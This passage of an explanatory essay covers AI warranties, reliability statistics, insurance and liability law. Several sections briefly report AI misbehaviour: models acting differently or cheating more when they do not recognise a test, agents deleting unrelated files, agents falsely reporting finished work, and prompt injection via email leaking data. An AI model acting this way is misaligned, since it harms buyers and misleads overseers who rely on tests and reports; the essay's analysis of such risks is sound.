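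Promises about conduct also need supporting terms, starting with access to logs and the right to suspend the agent. Clifford Chance finds that older contracts lack both. The seller should keep the logs somewhere the agent can't change them.

A log of actions will often be enough to prove a breach, because warranty liability doesn't depend on why the agent acted. This helps buyers, since an agent's reasons may be getting harder to discover. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Monitors commonly read both an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down, but a buyer who only has to show that the agent opened a forbidden folder doesn't need the reasoning.

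An agent that does nothing at all would break none of these conduct promises, so a buyer needs a promise about results as well.

### How many tests a promise needs

Suppose a seller tests its system on n tasks and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

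(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To support a promise of no more than one failure in 1,000 tasks, the seller therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and for one in 10,000 it needs about 30,000.

A system that is better than promised can still fail this test. One that fails once in 2,000 tasks, half the promised rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has only a 74% chance. A longer test of about 6,300 trials, with up to two failures allowed, is fairer to good systems. Passing it is equally strong evidence for the promise, and the system that fails once in 2,000 tasks has a 39% chance of doing so. Because good systems can fail either test, a careful seller will promise a failure rate much higher than the one it expects.

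The formula also requires the trials to be independent. A seller that runs 300 invoices ten times each has 3,000 trials. But if the system tends to repeat its mistakes on the same invoice, these count as only about 300 independent trials, which support a promise no stronger than one failure in 100. Buyers should ask how many different documents the seller used and how many suppliers they came from.

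Agents raise a further problem because they work in many steps. If a task takes 50 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.999^50 ≈ 95%

The agent fails about one task in 20, although it fails only one step in 1,000. To complete 999 tasks in 1,000, it could fail only about one step in 50,000. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that any failed step ruins the task. Agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the real failure rate may be lower, but an early mistake can also cause later ones. A warranty should therefore promise a rate of completed tasks, because a seller can truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy per step for an agent that fails one task in 20.

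### What the seller should pay

Suppose a system handles 100,000 tasks a year under a warranty that no more than 0.5% will fail, and the actual failure rate is 0.8%. The number of failures above the threshold is:

100,000 × (0.8% − 0.5%) = 300

If the contract gives the buyer a $50 credit for each of the 300 excess failures, the seller pays $15,000. But if each failure costs the buyer $2,000, all 800 failures cost $1.6 million, and the excess failures account for $600,000 of that. The credit covers 2.5% of the excess loss. In the earlier spending model, a developer that bore less than 5% of each loss spent nothing on reliability.

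The table compares other remedies, assuming the buyer pays $1 per task, or $100,000 a year.

| Remedy | Seller pays | Share of the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 credit per excess failure | $15,000 | 2.5% |
| Full refund of the year's fees | $100,000 | 17% |
| $1,000 per excess failure | $300,000 | 50% |
| $2,000 per excess failure | $600,000 | 100% |

A money-back guarantee looks generous compared with the credit, and a seller that expects to miss its target can't afford to offer one often. But the refund is the same whether the failure rate is 0.51% or 5%, so it gives a seller that already expects to miss the target no reason to keep the failure rate down, and it gives a seller close to the target a strong reason to dispute every error. A refund is also worth little on a cheap product such as the building firm's $240 subscription.

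A payment for each excess failure avoids the sudden jump, but the seller gains nothing by reducing failures below 0.5%, and the 500 failures that the warranty permits still cost the buyer $1 million. The parties could agree on a lower threshold or a bonus for beating it. They could also set the payment at $2,000, but a buyer with full cover has less reason to take its own precautions.

Article 2 allows the parties to fix damages in advance if the amount is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. An unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty, but $1,000 for a $2,000 loss should be safe. The buyer should check that the contract doesn't make a small credit the only remedy, because the buyer might be better off without the credit.

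The size of the payment also affects whether anybody measures the failures. In a random sample of 2,000 tasks, a system with a 0.8% failure rate would produce about 16 failures, compared with the 10 that the warranty allows. A system that met its warranty would produce 16 or more about one time in 20, so this would be weak evidence of a breach. A sample of 10,000 would produce about 80 failures against 50 allowed, which would be very hard to attribute to chance. But if each check costs $2, the larger sample would cost $20,000, more than the $15,000 the buyer would collect. If the warranty paid $1,000 per excess failure, the buyer would collect $300,000 using the same sample.

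### Why test results may not carry over to use

A seller can report two accurate scores from the same test and advertise the higher one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and variants.

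The Google researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so neither number predicts the error rate in an accounts office. The gap between them still matters for a contract, because a business that sends the same kind of document through a system every day may care more about consistency than about average accuracy, and a promise of "97% accurate" covers only the average. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, so anyone buying a system to read scanned invoices should test it on scans.

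Another difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. In 96% of runs in AISI's testing of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. Anthropic's own audit found that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company's system card gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

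A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a buyer could measure a 7% rate of cheating in an acceptance test that the model recognises as a test, then see a 34% rate in deployment.

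Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A seller could lose a contract because its agent misinterpreted the purpose of the buyer's test.

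Tests before the sale can overstate or understate how well a system will perform in use, so a warranty should define a breach by a random sample of the system's live work. The tests are still useful for choosing the threshold for a breach. Live sampling works well for invoices, because a clerk can check one in a minute or two. It is much more expensive for legal research, where an expert might need hours to check an answer. Sampling also finds failures only after they have happened, so it is a poor way to discover that an agent occasionally deletes databases.

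### Insurance behind the promise

A warranty is worth only as much as the seller can pay. A start-up that promises $1,000 for each excess failure could go bankrupt in a year with many failures, so some sellers buy insurance to cover the payouts.

Munich Re has offered one such product, aiSure, since 2018. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the AI seller gives its customers a performance guarantee and Munich Re covers what the seller owes under it. aiSure mainly addresses model drift, where a system gets worse because the world no longer resembles its training data. Armilla, a specialist insurance firm, sells AI liability cover, which it raised to $25 million in January 2026. It also offers a product warranty that AI vendors use to stand out when they sell to large companies. AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, advertises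 $50 million of cover, which depends on an audit against its own AIUC-1 standard.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI risk with 26 insurance products and exclusions. According to the insurers' public materials, AIUC covers 44 of the risks, Armilla's liability product covers 30, and aiSure covers 12. aiSure backs a specific, measurable promise, so its low count doesn't make it the weakest product. The researchers recorded what insurers advertise, and expect that a stricter reading of the actual policies would find less cover.

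Insurance could weaken the incentive the warranty was meant to create, because the insurer now pays for the failures. The effect depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the seller owes $1,000 for each failure above 0.5% on 100,000 tasks, and the insurer charges the expected payout plus 25%. A system with a 0.8% failure rate would cost $375,000 to insure, and one with a 0.6% rate would cost $125,000. The seller would save $250,000 by making the improvement, before any customer had claimed. But if the insurer can't tell the two systems apart, it may charge $250,000 for either one, and the improvement would not lower the seller's premium.

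Insurers mostly can't tell them apart, because they can't see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls that customers describe exist. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, calls this lack of information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. AIUC's audit is one response. Another is to evaluate the product directly, as Munich Re did before insuring an AI tool for screening mortgages. Insurers have done this sort of work before. CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the body that writes much of America's fire safety code.

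Past claims are a poor guide to setting premiums for AI. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect capability failures to become rarer as models improve, while the harm from misaligned systems may grow. An insurer that relied on old data could therefore charge too much to cover misread invoices and too little to cover agents that pursue the wrong goal.

There is also little evidence yet of what these policies pay. In *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026), the insurer Allianz reports that confirmed AI losses remain relatively low. It adds that most insurers aren't set up to track these losses and that many appear under cyber or product liability claims. An Allianz manager calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". That may be right, but an insurer can't calculate a premium from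 losses it hasn't identified. A buyer should ask how many claims an insurer has received and paid, because neither number can be inferred from a $50 million limit.

### The example of cybersecurity warranties

Security companies have made similar promises for about a decade. In 2016 SentinelOne offered its customers $1,000 for each computer that ransomware damaged despite its software, up to $1 million per company. In 2020 Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore asked whether warranties like this fix a problem in the market or are just a marketing trick.

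A warranty with a large maximum payment can be cheap to offer. If one customer in 1,000 ever claims the full $1 million, the warranty costs the seller an average of $1,000 per customer. Conditions can reduce the cost further, such as one that ends the warranty if the customer misses a software update. A buyer therefore learns more about the product from the conditions than from the maximum payment.

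An accuracy warranty for AI is more informative than a security warranty in one respect. The invoice system makes mistakes every day, so the buyer can find out within a quarter whether the promise was good. A company that buys security software may go for years without a serious attack and never learn how well the software works. A promise that an agent won't delete a live database is more like the security warranty, because the failure is rare and expensive and the seller can easily blame the customer's settings.

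Cyber insurance is a less encouraging comparison. Insurers became better at pricing the risk than at reducing it. According to CSIS, the market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

While specialists offer new cover, many ordinary insurers are excluding AI-related losses from their existing policies. ISO, a company whose standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who says insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and cites a report that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.

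A filing lets an insurer exclude AI, but the insurer might not do so. The think tank RAND studied the filings and found no data on how many insurers had adopted the ISO forms (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*). The largest group of insurers in RAND's study neither covers nor excludes AI explicitly. Their customers may well have cover, but might have to fight for it.

The ISO exclusions would make little difference to the invoice dispute, because they concern bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, and the wholesaler has lost only money. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is a bigger threat to a seller that gives warranties. It applies to several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions insurance, which might otherwise pay when a technology company's product doesn't perform. It excludes nearly every use of AI, and even what a company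 tells outsiders about its AI. A seller whose policy has this exclusion might have to pay for a broken accuracy promise entirely from its own funds.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, says broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). CSIS goes further, arguing that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That seems too strong for everyday uses of AI, since companies have bought it for years on terms that leave them almost no claim against the seller. But CSIS also notes that most people assume existing policies cover AI. Buyers may have accepted these terms partly because they thought their own insurers would pay, and they will find out whether that is true as their policies come up for renewal.

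Insurance exclusions give a buyer that loses cover more reason to demand a warranty, and a seller that loses cover more reason to refuse one. Whether exclusions lead to more or fewer warranties will therefore depend on bargaining power. Clifford Chance thinks customers may be able to negotiate better warranties and higher liability caps for expensive or custom-built agents, but perhaps not for off-the-shelf tools.

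Even willing insurers will limit how much they promise, because many of their customers depend on the same few models. If one faulty update makes 200 deployers break their warranties in the same week, an insurer that covers each for up to $50 million could owe $10 billion. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such losses across many policyholders at once.

Insurers may also refuse to cover risks that the customer could remove. An agent is especially easy to hijack if it can read private data, receive content from strangers and send messages, because a hidden instruction in an email could make it leak the data. Leung and colleagues argue for removing one of these three abilities before turning to insurance. A seller could turn that advice into a conduct warranty, for instance by promising that an agent with access to the wholesaler's bank details will never open an email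 from an unknown sender. An auditor could check the promise before the sale.

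## Rules that stop sellers from disclaiming

A hospital group can refuse to sign until the vendor promises a level of performance and backs that promise with insurance. A building firm with a $20 subscription has to accept the seller's terms or go without the product, so it needs rules that those terms can't override. A few such rules exist, and legislators and academics have proposed more for AI.

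### Defects the seller knows about

Under section 3.05(b) of the American Law Institute's 2009 principles for software contracts, anyone who supplies software for money gives a warranty against hidden material defects and cannot disclaim it.

The law professors Robert Hillman and Maureen O'Rourke drafted the principles and explained them to computer scientists in *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*. A defect is material if it amounts to a material breach, roughly meaning that the buyer doesn't get the main thing it paid for. A defect is hidden if the testing that the buyer did or should have done would not have revealed it.

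The seller must also have known about the defect when it supplied the software. Hillman (2010) explains in *Contract Law in Context* that a seller isn't liable if it has received reports of a problem but hasn't had reasonable time to investigate them. Nor is it liable for problems it discovers only after the sale, or for those caused by a use it didn't know about. The rule doesn't cover harmless bugs or bugs with a reasonable workaround.

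The rule would apply to AI that customers use over the internet, because the principles cover contracts for access to software as well as sales and licences. Under the principles, Marquette University would not have had to show that it had bought goods, but it would have had to show that Kuali knew about the bug.

Hillman would ban disclaimers because he considers hiding a serious defect close to fraud. He thinks an "as is" clause should protect a seller from problems it doesn't know about, but not when it knows that the software is largely worthless to the buyer and that the buyer can't reasonably find this out. He also quotes Cem Kaner, a software tester and lawyer, who wrote in 2000 that publishers of mass-market software had found many of their customers' defects before release and chosen not to fix them.

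Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which rarely agree, wrote a joint letter opposing the rule. Software companies argued that it conflicted with existing law and would lead to more lawsuits, and that sellers should at least be able to disclaim it. A committee of corporate lawyers complained about the cost of notifying users. Hillman and O'Rourke replied that the rule only restates existing duties of good faith and disclosure, and that courts have long experience deciding what counts as a material breach. Hillman suggested that a list on the seller's website would sometimes be enough to notify users, and that an email would be enough in other cases.

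Hillman argues that the resistance showed why the duty needed spelling out, even if the rule only restates existing law. But the principles are only guidance until a court adopts them, and no court appears to have adopted section 3.05(b) in the 17 years since. For now, buyers have to rely on older law such as *Hill v. Jones*, a 1986 Arizona case about termites in a house, in which the court treated silence about a known fact as potentially equivalent to a false statement. Fraud is usually harder to prove than a breach of warranty.

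### When a developer's tests find a harmful behaviour

Suppose a developer tests its AI agent on 20,000 tasks before release, and in 20 of them (0.1%) the agent deletes files unrelated to the task. The developer publishes nothing about these failures and sells the agent "as is" to an accounting firm for $6,000 a year. The firm gives the agent 5,000 tasks a year, so it can expect about five deletions. If each deletion costs the firm $2,000, it would lose about $10,000 a year.

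Under section 3.05(b), the firm would have a strong claim. The developer knew about the deletions from its own tests. The defect is probably material, since the expected loss is larger than the price. It is also hidden, because even a careful trial of 100 tasks would probably have missed it:

0.999^100 ≈ 90% chance of seeing no deletions

At a failure rate of 5%, the same trial would almost certainly have revealed the problem, and the developer could argue that the firm should have found it. If the agent deleted files only once in a million tasks, the firm would expect one deletion in 200 years, which is hardly material. The rule therefore helps most with failures that are too rare for a customer to find in a trial but common enough to cost it money. Developers are much better placed to find these failures because they can afford to run 20,000 tests.

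The developer might deny that it was "aware" of the deletions. A programmer commenting on Kaner's blog post *A first look at the proposed Principles of the Law of Software* pointed out that noticing a limitation in code isn't the same as knowing its consequences. AI developers run many of their tests automatically, so the record of the 20 deletions could be in a log that nobody has read. Kaner asks how many customers must report a bug before the company counts as knowing about it, and how long the company may take to investigate.

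Suppose the developer publishes the 0.1% rate in its system card. According to Hillman and O'Rourke, a seller has disclosed a defect when a reasonable user would understand that it exists and what it is. If the figure is on page 140 of a 200-page card, in a table headed "out-of-scope destructive actions", a software company's engineers may well find and understand it, but the accounting firm probably won't. Similarly, when Kaner read the public bug database for Apache, a widely used web server, he found many reports incomprehensible, although they may have been very useful to the people fixing the bugs.

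A long system card should therefore not count as disclosure to an ordinary customer unless it comes with a shorter notice. One sentence on the sign-up page would be enough: "In about one task in 1,000, the agent deletes files it was not asked to touch." The developer would then owe nothing under section 3.05(b), even if it never fixed the problem. The firm would still face five deletions a year, but it could keep backups or buy a different agent.

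Disclosure can also help attackers. Kaner notes some evidence that criminals exploit certain security flaws much more after publication. If a developer knows of a prompt that makes its agent leak passwords, it could reasonably publish how often such attacks succeed without publishing the prompt.

A more serious worry is that the rule rewards sellers for not testing. Another reader of Kaner's post predicted that companies would test less so that they could claim ignorance, and that careful companies would lose customers because they had the longest lists of defects. Kaner replied that an untested product brings bad reviews and expensive support calls. Customers' complaints would also soon make the company aware of its bugs, which it would then have to disclose to later buyers.

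Hillman's reply works well for software that crashes, but less well for an agent that falsely reports having finished its work, because customers may never notice. He argues that a duty to disclose won't discourage sellers from learning about defects, since they inevitably learn about them while building the software. That is only partly true of AI, because testing whether a model deceives its users is often a separate project that a developer can skip. A rule that also covered defects the seller *should* have known about would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, but courts would have to decide how much testing is enough.

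Sellers might also get around the rule by capping their liability. If a court enforced a $100 cap, the accounting firm would have a warranty that nobody could disclaim but that wasn't worth suing over. Hillman's comparison with fraud gives courts a good reason not to enforce such a cap.

### US consumer statutes

Under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a federal law from 1975, a company that gives a consumer a written warranty on a product can't disclaim the implied warranties. The Act doesn't require companies to give written warranties. If a company gives a limited warranty, it can make the implied warranties expire with it, as long as the period is reasonable. A consumer who wins can usually recover legal fees, which makes a small claim more attractive to a lawyer.

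Because a written warranty triggers the ban on disclaimers, the law can discourage companies from giving one. Suppose a company sells a $200 home robot with an AI assistant. A written promise to replace any robot that stops recognising its owner's voice would cost the company $6 per robot and let it charge $10 more, for a gain of $4. But if the promise also prevents the company from disclaiming merchantability, and the resulting claims cost another $7 per robot, the company would lose $3. It will therefore make no promise and disclaim merchantability, leaving the customer with neither warranty. Many manufacturers give written warranties anyway because customers expect one with a car or a fridge, but few people expect one with an AI assistant.

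Some states, such as Massachusetts, bar disclaimers of implied warranties in consumer sales of goods even if the seller has given no written warranty.

California's Song-Beverly Act gives consumers an implied warranty of merchantability on most new consumer goods. As under Magnuson-Moss, a company that gives an express warranty can't disclaim the implied ones. A company that gives no express warranty can still sell "as is", but only with a conspicuous notice attached to the goods. The notice must tell the buyer before the sale, in simple language, that the buyer takes the entire risk as to quality and performance and will pay for all necessary repairs (requirements reprinted in Fortnow and Kim). Few companies would want that notice on a new robot, because it would lose them far more sales than a disclaimer buried in the terms of service.

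Both laws are a poor fit for most AI. Magnuson-Moss covers tangible products that people normally use for personal, family or household purposes. The robot qualifies, but a chatbot subscription probably doesn't, and neither does the wholesaler's invoice system.

### Digital content in the EU and the UK

The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770), which has applied since 2022, sets a quality standard for digital content and digital services, including chatbot subscriptions, whether or not the seller has given a warranty. It also protects consumers who provide personal data instead of paying, unless the company uses the data only to provide the service or comply with the law. A company that offers a free chatbot and trains its models on users' conversations could therefore owe those users the same standard as paying customers.

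Under the directive, a service must be fit for the normal uses of services of its type and perform as well as consumers can reasonably expect. Public statements by the seller, or by companies further up the supply chain, generally count towards that expectation. Suppose a Spanish student pays €20 a month for an AI tutor whose website advertises that it solves 95% of school algebra problems correctly. In the US, an entire-agreement clause might keep that figure out of the contract, but under the directive a term that excludes the consumer's rights isn't binding.

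The seller can supply something below the required standard only if it tells the consumer which feature falls short and the consumer separately and expressly accepts this. A line in the terms of service saying the product "may make mistakes" would not be enough, but a tick box beside the words "this tutor gets about one algebra problem in five wrong" probably would be. Many students would tick it without thinking, but the company would still have to disclose a specific weakness at the time of sale.

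The directive was not drafted with generative AI in mind, and its standard has the familiar weakness that it may excuse faults shared by every product. If every AI tutor makes the same mistakes, it is hard to say that consumers can reasonably expect better.

The rules on updates suit AI better than the American rule, which applies to the condition of the goods at the time of sale. The seller must keep a subscription up to standard for as long as it lasts, including by supplying security updates. If the seller replaces the model with one that is noticeably worse for the student, the student can normally cancel without charge within 30 days, unless the seller lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

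If a fault appears during the subscription, the seller also has to prove that the service met the standard. The student would still have to point to a fault, and one wrong answer wouldn't be enough, but the company would then have to produce its test results. The American wholesaler, by contrast, had to check 2,000 invoices at its own expense.

The remedies are modest. The seller must fix the fault free of charge within a reasonable time, and if it doesn't, the consumer can get a price reduction or end the contract. The directive leaves compensation for other losses to national law. Refunding one customer a few euros won't change a developer's plans, but consumer organisations can bring claims for many customers at once under a separate EU directive from 2020. If a million subscribers each got back €5 a month for six months, the company would lose €30 million.

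The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 similarly requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described, and doesn't let sellers exclude these duties. In most cases the consumer must have paid, so users of free chatbots get less protection than in the EU. Consumers also get less help proving that a fault existed from the start, because the law presumes this only if the fault appears within six months. If the seller pointed out a specific defect to the consumer before the sale, the consumer can't complain about it later.

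Under the UK Act, if digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the seller must repair it or pay compensation. This provision is particularly relevant to AI agents, because someone whose agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim under it. A seller can limit this liability only with a term that is fair to the consumer.

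Both laws protect only consumers, so they don't help the building firm or the wholesaler. The directive does allow member states to extend the same rights to start-ups and other small businesses. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a British business can ask a court to strike out an unreasonable exclusion in a supplier's standard terms, but it has no guaranteed minimum standard. Hillman and O'Rourke had to decide whether a rule limiting sellers' power to disable software remotely should cover businesses as well as consumers. They protected all firms because many small ones can't afford a lawyer and are more like consumers than like large companies, and this reasoning applies equally well to AI.

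The company that sells the AI tutor owes the student the minimum standard even if the developer of the underlying model has disclaimed everything. The directive says that the deployer must have a right of recourse against whoever caused the fault, but leaves the details to national law. (The EU's Product Liability Directive deals with injuries and some other harm to individuals.)

### Proposals for AI

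Fortnow and Kim would go much further than any of these laws. They propose that courts stop enforcing standard terms for AI, except those on permitted uses. In their example, from Amazon's terms for Alexa, a sentence that limits the software to Alexa-enabled products for personal use would bind the customer, but the next sentence, which brings in terms from other pages, would not. They would also apply the UCC to all AI products, and to AI services by analogy.

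This would restore the implied warranties and full damages to anyone who had accepted standard terms. But the exception for permitted uses gives sellers an obvious way around the rule. The company that sells the builder's assistant could forbid customers to use it for quotes above $1,000. If courts enforced that restriction, the builder would have broken the terms by using the assistant for a house extension, and the company would have much of the protection of a disclaimer. Courts would need to ignore such restrictions when the company advertises the assistant for that work.

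The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers, with breach of an express warranty as one of the grounds. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group better known for trying to limit lawsuits.

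The bill defines an express warranty as any "material, positive statement, affirmation of fact, promise, or description" about the AI system. Unlike the UCC, it doesn't require the statement to be part of the basis of the bargain. The claimant would have to prove that the system didn't match the statement and that this caused harm, which includes financial injury. They would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, whereas the UCC's four years generally start at delivery. The bill would also apply to harm and conduct from before it was passed, so lawyers could search a developer's old marketing for promises.

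Section 201 of the bill would bar a developer from using a contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that the bill covers. The definition of a deployer includes a business that uses AI in its own work, so this would protect the wholesaler. A similar ban would apply to terms and conditions, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* describes as contracts with consumers. These bans would probably cover class-action waivers and many arbitration clauses, and perhaps an entire-agreement clause that kept a website's accuracy figure out of court. A $240 cap on a $20,000 loss looks unreasonable, but a $5 million cap negotiated by two large companies might be allowed.

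The AI LEAD Act has two weaknesses for warranty claims. It refers to harm to a "business or consumer", but it allows only individuals, classes of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general to sue, so a company such as the wholesaler might have no claim of its own. The warranty claim also depends on what the developer has said, so a developer could reduce its risk by saying less, though it would still face the bill's other claims for careless design, inadequate warnings and dangerous defects.

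The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Cynthia Lummis, offers developers the opposite bargain. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for its system's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and give professionals clear documentation of the system's known limitations and failure modes.

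The required specification is much more detailed than the marketing buyers usually see. It includes the hidden instructions the model receives, any "constitution" used in its training, and the guidance given to the people who rate its answers. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety. The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the system fails. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity for later harm that the missing update caused.

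The RISE Act's immunity could eliminate warranty claims. The bill defines an error to include failing at a task that the product "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing", which nearly defines a broken promise. Suppose the developer of an AI medical scribe honestly advertises that it records 99% of prescribed drugs, but the true figure is 96%. A clinic probably could not recover its losses, because the bill makes exceptions for recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud and knowing misrepresentation, but not for an honest mistake.

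Section 3.05(b) also rewards disclosure, but on stricter terms than the RISE Act. A seller avoids liability only for the known defects it has disclosed, and its other promises remain enforceable unless it has validly excluded them. The RISE Act would also protect a developer that published the required documents from liability for errors it hadn't discovered. Professionals would learn much more about how the developer meant the model to behave, but the developer would have much less financial reason to make it behave that way.

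Neither bill has become law. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed that bill as introduced, and in June, PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* listed the RISE Act as in the Senate Commerce Committee. There is no sign that either has advanced since, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

*Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, are preparing legislation that includes company liability. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Hawley has announced another bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. President Trump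 and many other Republicans have urged restraint, mainly because of competition with China. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a commitment to certain safety values at the White House in September. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but customers can't sue over a promise that is only morally binding.

### Prices, small firms and open-weight models

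The main objection to mandatory warranties is that they raise prices and favour large companies. Suppose that keeping records and handling claims costs any seller $500,000 a year. A company with a million subscribers can recover this by charging each one 50 cents more. A start-up with 5,000 subscribers would have to charge each one an extra $100 for a product that costs $240, and one bad month of claims could bankrupt it.

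This objection is strongest against Fortnow and Kim's proposal, which exposes the seller of a cheap product to its customers' full losses. It is much weaker against section 3.05(b), which a start-up could satisfy by writing one clear sentence about each serious defect it knows of. The EU directive falls in between, because its standard remedies cost the seller little more than the repair or the price it charged.

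A legislature could also set a minimum for liability caps instead of banning them. In the earlier example, paying ten builders $20,000 each would have added $200 to each of 1,000 subscriptions. If the law required every cap to be at least ten times the yearly price, each builder would recover $2,400, which would add $24 to each subscription. The seller would then bear 12% of each builder's loss. In the spending model, the developer had no reason to invest in reliability if it bore less than 5% of the loss, and 12% is well above that threshold.

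Mandatory warranties can even help small companies. A customer who can't judge an unknown start-up's product may choose a famous brand to be safe. If both sellers owe the same minimum warranty, buying from the start-up is less risky, provided it can pay claims.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case because their developers often give them away, can't see how people use them, and can't recall faulty copies. The rules treat such developers very differently.

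| Rule | Whom it protects | Main remedy | Easiest way round it | A free open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3.05(b) | Anyone who pays for software | Damages | Disclose the defect | Not covered |
| Magnuson-Moss and Song-Beverly | Consumers who buy goods | Repair, refund or damages, plus legal fees | Give no written warranty and sell "as is" | Probably not covered |
| EU directive | Consumers who pay with money or data | Repair, price reduction or cancellation | Get separate consent to a stated weakness | Normally not covered |
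| UK Act | Mainly consumers who pay | Repair or price reduction | Point out the defect before the sale | Mostly not covered |
| Fortnow and Kim | Anyone on standard terms | Full damages | Restrict the permitted uses | Unclear |
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, perhaps not businesses | Damages, plus legal fees | Say less | Covered |

Exempting free models leaves a gap when another company charges for running them. Suppose a developer's tests show that its free model deletes files in 0.1% of tasks, and the developer doesn't disclose this. A hosting company then sells the accounting firm access to the model. The firm would have no claim against either company under section 3.05(b), because the developer received no money and the hosting company didn't know about the defect.

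The AI LEAD Act would close that gap, but it might go too far. It has no exemption for developers who charge nothing. It protects developers from liability for other people's modifications only in claims about dangerous defects, and only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm. A university that published a free model with a benchmark score might face a warranty claim from someone it had never dealt with. The university could argue that the score described its own version and not one that someone else had modified, but it might prefer to publish no score at all.

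The policy analyst Dean Ball suggests leaving more of this to judges. Under his draft law in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), courts should consider how a developer distributed its model and whether anyone had "material control" over the system when the harm occurred. Material control means both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in that setting. A developer usually has it over a model on its own servers, but not over a copy that somebody else has downloaded. The draft creates no presumption either way and doesn't specify how much weight courts should give these factors.

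Control is a sensible basis for a promise about performance, since a company can't keep an agent reliable without being able to update it. Control matters much less for a promise about test results. A developer that gives its model away can't stop other people's copies from deleting files, but it can still report that the model deleted files in 20 of 20,000 tests.

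## Injured outsiders, undetected failures and very large losses

Even a warranty that the seller cannot disclaim is a promise to the buyer, and some of the people an AI system harms will not have bought it. Suppose a landlord pays $8,000 for an AI controller to run the boiler in a block of flats. One night the controller closes an air vent to save heat, and carbon monoxide leaks into the building. A tenant spends a week in hospital, and the café on the ground floor closes for four days and loses $6,000 in trade. The landlord may have a warranty claim against the seller, but the tenant and the café have no contract with the seller.

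### Privity

The rule of privity normally stops outsiders from suing on somebody else's warranty. Section 2-318 of the UCC relaxes that rule, and the drafters gave states three versions to choose from.

| Version | Who can use the buyer's warranty | Type of harm | The tenant | The café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
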